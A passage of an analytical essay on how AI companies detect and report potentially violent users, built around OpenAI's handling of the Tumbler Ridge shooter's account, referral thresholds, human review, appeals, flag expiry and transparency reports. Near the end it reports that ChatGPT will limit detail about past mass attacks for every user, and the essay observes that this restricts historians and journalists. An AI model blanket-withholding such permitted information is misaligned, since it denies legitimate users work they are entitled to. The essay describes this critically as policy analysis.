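Most of this discussion concerns the danger of flagging harmless people, but the best-known recent failure was missing a dangerous one. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five of the dead were children, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026), and the attack wounded 27 other people.

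OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Reviewers then considered whether its user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so the company made no referral. 1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's test for referral at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

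O'Leary did not describe the conversations. According to Israel National News, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. The Standard adds that about a dozen employees took part in the debate.

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and victims' families are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They say that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team. They also say the decision belonged to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely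 false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the American judge to send the victims' cases to Canadian courts, where most of the witnesses are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

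Without seeing the chats, outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake this was. If the user was plainly planning an attack, the reviewers misapplied their own rule. If she wrote only violent fantasies, they may have applied it correctly, and the rule required too much evidence. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026), Altman apologised for not alerting the police, but the apology doesn't settle which mistake it was.

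In either case, a lower detection threshold would have changed nothing, because the classifier had already flagged the account and people had read the conversations. The miss came later, in the decision about whether to contact the police. Closing the account also achieved little, because the shooter had used a second one, which OpenAI discovered after the attack.

### How OpenAI's reporting rule changed

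OpenAI has since made its test for contacting the police easier to meet. O'Leary wrote that the criteria are now "more flexible", because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police. She said OpenAI worked on these criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work apparently began before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the older test, though such a review might have identified this one.

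On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million. The company gave no earlier figure and no breakdown by outcome. The 200 could include 150 people who were preparing attacks or only five, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how precise the referrals were or how many dangerous users it failed to report.

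OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child-abuse material to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of police referrals. A reviewer who refers a user for possible violence has to predict what that person will do, whereas an abuse image already exists when it is reported.

If OpenAI responded to Tumbler Ridge by reporting everyone who describes shooting people, it would also report novelists, gamers, frightened students and people with intrusive thoughts. OpenAI has not said how many people who wrote such things it banned in 2025 without anyone getting hurt. If 10,000 users resembled the shooter and one of them went on to kill, reporting all of them would send police to 9,999 others, but if there were only 20, reporting them all would be an easy decision. No one can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would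 have prevented the attack the following February.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). A legal duty to report would stop executives from weighing a user's threat against the company's reputation. But a company that is penalized heavily for each threat it fails to report, and not at all when police question a harmless user, will report too many people. Douek makes this argument about laws that punish platforms for individual posts. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by judging a company on its whole system, as financial regulators check whether banks have proper controls, though that would be little comfort to the families in Tumbler Ridge.

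OpenAI is also adding responses less severe than a police report. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times. Douek recommends graded remedies of this sort, and a wrongful pause harms a user far less than a wrongful police visit. Another new measure limits detail about past mass attacks regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, so it will also restrict historians and journalists.

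### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Nearly every company that defends automated detection promises human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess a flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act against the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI gives no figure for how often staff dismiss a flag.

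Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

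*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. It reported that staff followed the incorrect scores less often than the correct ones, although nobody had told them which were which.

One likely reason for the difference is the information each group had. The hotline staff had heard what the caller alleged, while the radiologists were looking at the same scan that the software had supposedly read. A moderator who sees one post with a score beside it is in the radiologists' position. Moderators would probably catch more errors if they judged the post before seeing the score and could read the rest of the conversation. This hasn't been shown for extremist content, and two studies from other professions can't show it.

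More context also means reading more of a person's private messages. This harms anyone the software flagged by mistake, which is one reason to count the harm of a needless review as 1 rather than 0.

Reviewers also offer little protection when a rule itself is wrong. A moderator who admires Pankhurst still has to apply the ban on inciting vandalism. A company could let moderators refer such cases to the people who write the rules, who would then at least learn when a rule repeatedly conflicts with moderators' judgment.

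### Appeals, expiry and published tests

People can appeal only if they know that action has been taken against them. Users who lose an account can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews such appeals. But users may never find out that a reviewer has read their conversation or that their name has gone to the police. Telling a suspect about a police report could endanger others, so someone else has to check those cases, such as an auditor who examines a sample of referrals afterwards.

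Appeals also need to be decided quickly. If a company restores a post about a Saturday march on the following Tuesday, it records a corrected error, but the organisers have lost their audience. Appeals can't fix errors in the rule itself if users can argue only that the rule was misapplied. Companies also seldom offer an equal remedy for misses. The people who reported the Kenosha event 455 times needed a way to get a second decision before the protest.

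Letting flags expire limits the damage from old mistakes. If a student writes something violent at 16, the flag should not still affect how a company treats her at 26. ChatGPT now keeps short notes about earlier conversations that raised serious safety concerns, and NeuronFeed reports that it stores them for limited periods. These notes can be wrong, and in more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A program that relies on an inaccurate note may treat a harmless question as a warning sign.

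Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of deleting flags too soon. Eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so a rule that deleted all flags after six months would have erased this one. A company could instead lift restrictions on an account after a few months without further trouble, but keep evidence of a possible threat to life for longer. A small team would hold that evidence and open it only after a new flag or a change in the reporting rule. Flags for strong opinions alone would not justify longer storage and could expire within weeks.

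Published test results would let outsiders judge whether any of these safeguards work. OpenAI has promised its first community safety report for early 2027, with updates every six months, and O'Leary committed the company to reassessing its detection thresholds periodically. A useful report would give the share of police referrals that investigators considered justified, the share of flags that reviewers dismissed, and the results of reviewing a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. It would also show how often the classifier flags harmless text about violence, including political argument, fiction and history.

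A company can publish error rates like these without revealing which words trigger the detector, so publishing them need not help people evade it. But companies that publish their failures invite criticism that silent companies avoid. Douek proposes requiring disclosure by law and having regulators verify the figures, because a platform can easily report more removals by making worse decisions.
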